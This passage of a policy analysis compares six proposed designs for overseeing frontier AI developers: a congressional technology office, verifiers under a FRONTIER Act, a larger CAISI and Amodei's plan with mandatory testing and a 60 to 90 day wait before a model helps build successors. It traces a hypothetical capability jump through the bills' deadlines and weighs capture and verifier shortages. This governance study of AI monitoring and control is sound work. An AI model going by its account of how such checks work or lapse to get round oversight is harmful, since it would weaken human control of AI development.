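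Companies and large investors would pay into a common fund, with no contributor providing more than 20 percent. The fund would therefore need at least five contributors. There are about five frontier developers, so it would probably need investors too. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not say who would choose the first members, which is a significant gap because the panel would have only its reputation to rely on.

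The panel would avoid most of the measurement problems that make AI harder to score than a budget, because checking whether someone has the power to halt a training run is much easier than estimating how dangerous the run is. But a company could answer all three questions perfectly and still have poor safeguards.

Rosenbacke and colleagues present the proposal as a first step. They would later add supervisors inside companies, whose power to stop certain actions would come first from contracts and eventually from law. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

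### A larger CAISI

Enlarging CAISI would be simpler than creating a new body, since the centre already tests models. Obernolte thinks it needs $100 million a year, which is nearly seven times its 2026 funding and more than CBO's whole budget.

More money would pay for better salaries and harder tests, but it would not give CAISI the right to test a model whose developer refused, or stop the White House from halting publication again. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed part of the solution, mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). CAISI's director would also need protection from dismissal and a duty to publish, neither of which is in Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law.

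Private verification would need a stronger CAISI too. To license a verifier, the under secretary must find every part of its testing plan adequate. Officials who could not run such tests themselves would have to take the applicant's word for much of it.

### Amodei's plan

On November 30, 2026, Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

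- Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with employee-like access.
- A much stronger model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days.
- The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

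The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a model before it speeds up the next round of research. A "qualified agency" could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models, with an exemption for safety work.

Both Amodei's plan and the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop training, but the FRONTIER Act would allow this only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Amodei's plan could block training earlier, when a model crosses a threshold and its safeguards have not kept up. Acting earlier is safer if the thresholds are good, but choosing them would bring back the problems of measuring capability.

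The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Amodei instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

### The six designs side by side

| Design | Who appoints | What it can see | What it produces | What a finding triggers | Who could shut it down |
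|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Office of Technology | A board of legislators from both parties | Agency data, public research and what companies volunteer | Replies within 14 days, and longer assessments | Nothing automatic | Congress, by withholding money |
| Office modelled on the OBR | A minister, with a parliamentary committee's consent | Mainly the government's own plans and data | Regular public forecasts | A public judgment, if the government writes rules to judge against | Parliament, by changing the law |
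| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Developers hire them from a list that the Commerce Department licenses | The biggest developers' records, staff and systems | Reports at least every six months | A referral to the commerce secretary, who may order a stop | The Commerce Department, by revoking licences |
| Panel on companies' answers | Undecided | What companies say in public | A published judgment of each answer | Publicity | Its funders, by leaving |
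| Larger CAISI | The commerce secretary | Models that companies submit | Evaluations that it may publish | Nothing automatic | The administration, unless Congress puts the centre into law |
| Amodei's plan | Depends on the agency that Congress chooses | Test results, and companies' internal work through embedded evaluators | Risk assessments and test results | A possible block on training or release | Congress, by repealing the law |

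### One capability jump under two designs

Suppose that on March 1 a very large developer finishes a model that does in a day the AI research that took its predecessor a week. The company reports the speedup and plans to use the model immediately to help build the next one. The company, model and dates are invented, but the deadlines below come from the two bills.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company's verifier already has access. Suppose it tests for ten days and decides on March 11 that the safeguards it approved in its last report are no longer adequate.

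| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| March 18 | The verifier reports to the company and the under secretary |
| March 25 | The company tells the verifier what it will do |
| April 1 | The verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough |
| April 8 | The company sends its response and the verifier's opinion to the under secretary |

The company can use the model throughout these five weeks. If the verifier instead decided on March 11 that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary by March 14. The secretary could then halt use of the model at once with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and could follow it with a renewable 90-day final order.

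The verifier might struggle to justify that referral because faster research is not itself a catastrophe. The verifier would have to explain how the model could soon contribute to dozens of deaths or $1 billion in damage. The secretary could also ignore the referral. The bill requires the secretary to notify Congress within three days of issuing an order, but not after declining to issue one. State attorneys general who had signed up would receive the referral, so Congress might first hear of it from one of them, such as California's.

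This assumes that the company used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If it had achieved the same jump with better algorithms and without exceeding that threshold, the model would fall outside the law.

The Congressional Office of Technology would have no right to hear about the jump on March 1. If the company announced it on March 10 and a senator asked the office that day what it meant, the office would have to reply by March 24. Its analysts could compare the announcement with public test results, ask the company for a briefing, and explain what Congress could do, but they could not inspect the model or check the company's account against its records. A full assessment would need the board's approval, and at OTA's usual pace it would arrive after the company had replaced the model.

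The senator would still have an independent explanation written for Congress, which the FRONTIER Act does not provide. Legislators of either party could ask follow-up questions and get help drafting a bill.

### Could the industry or the White House capture the checkers?

Companies that hire their own verifiers have a reason to choose lenient ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it and approved its accounts before both firms collapsed.

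The FRONTIER Act's main check on verifiers is that they can lose their licence if models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But because catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier might keep its licence for many years. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is probably necessary to get anyone to take the job, but it removes another reason to be careful.

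A better solution would be for companies to pay into a common fund and for someone else to assign the verifiers. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose such a fund for evaluators who work inside companies. Congress could add this to the FRONTIER Act without changing much else.

The White House could also capture the system. The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary, who has no fixed term. Very large developers need not hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary first licenses one able to take the work, so an administration that disliked the law could delay this requirement by licensing nobody. This is a realistic worry, because President Trump has dismissed the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax".

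Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, fears the opposite. He complained that Amodei had written pages on controlling AI and nothing on controlling the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reported. The FRONTIER Act addresses this fairly well. A final stop order would need written reasons, would expire unless the secretary renewed it, and could be challenged in court. It would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill therefore does much more to restrain a secretary who stops too many models than one who stops too few.

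### Are there enough verifiers?

Several very large developers would each need continuous monitoring, which is more than METR's staff of about 35 could provide. The best candidates for this work could earn more at the developers. The FRONTIER Act lets verifiers subcontract specialist work, for example on biological weapons, and GAO's yearly reports would show whether there was a staff shortage, but neither measure would train anyone.

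The timetable allows for a slow start. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the under secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. Even if the first licence followed immediately, companies could wait until mid-2028 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year, two years after the bill became law. Models improve a great deal in that time. The secretary's emergency powers would apply from the start, but at first the secretary would have no verifiers to advise when to use them.

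### Would checking slow American companies down?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has called Amodei's approach a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting that models would wait in line for approval, as new drugs and aircraft do for years, and that China would win.

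This is a fair criticism of mandatory approval before release, but the FRONTIER Act does not require approval. A company could release a model while its verifier was still examining it. The criticism applies more to Amodei's plan. He believes American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. A 90-day wait is a quarter to a half of that lead, and it would recur with each much stronger model.

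The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to slow China down as well. Whether the lead would survive would depend largely on how well those controls worked and how much AI was speeding up AI research.

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks slowing AI down is not enough and wants to ban superintelligent AI. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

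### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

Large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence standards more easily than new competitors can, as TheBlaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues. The best-known plan adds to this concern because it comes from the head of one of the largest developers.

The FRONTIER Act deals with the cost quite well. A start-up would not have to hire a verifier until it had earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI within three years. But requiring both conditions may be too generous. A company with rich investors could spend $20 billion on a dangerous model and still avoid verification if it had earned only $4 billion.

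Influence over standards is harder to prevent. Verifiers would propose their own testing methods, and most people with the skills to design them have worked for or with the leading companies. The bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding and check their staff for conflicts of interest, which would make the problem easier to see but not remove it.

### Is advice without power worth having?

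A Congressional Office of Technology could be right about a dangerous model and have no effect. CBO's advice has influence because Congress has attached rules to it, but H.R. 10946 attaches none to the new office's work. The panel on companies' answers could be ignored just as easily. Its designers cite a Swedish body called Lagrådet, in which senior judges say publicly whether a proposed law is sound before parliament votes. The judges cannot block a law, but if the government goes ahead, the public can see what they objected to.

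Congress would find it much harder to create a body with real power. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* gives them 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a Trump veto. The current bills will lapse when the new Congress begins, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

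An advisory office would be easier to set up. Because OTA's 1972 act is still in force, Congress could restart the office by funding it in one of the spending bills it has to pass anyway. The 14-day service would need new legislation, but Congress could include it in the same bill. A president is unlikely to veto an entire spending bill over an office that costs $6 million.
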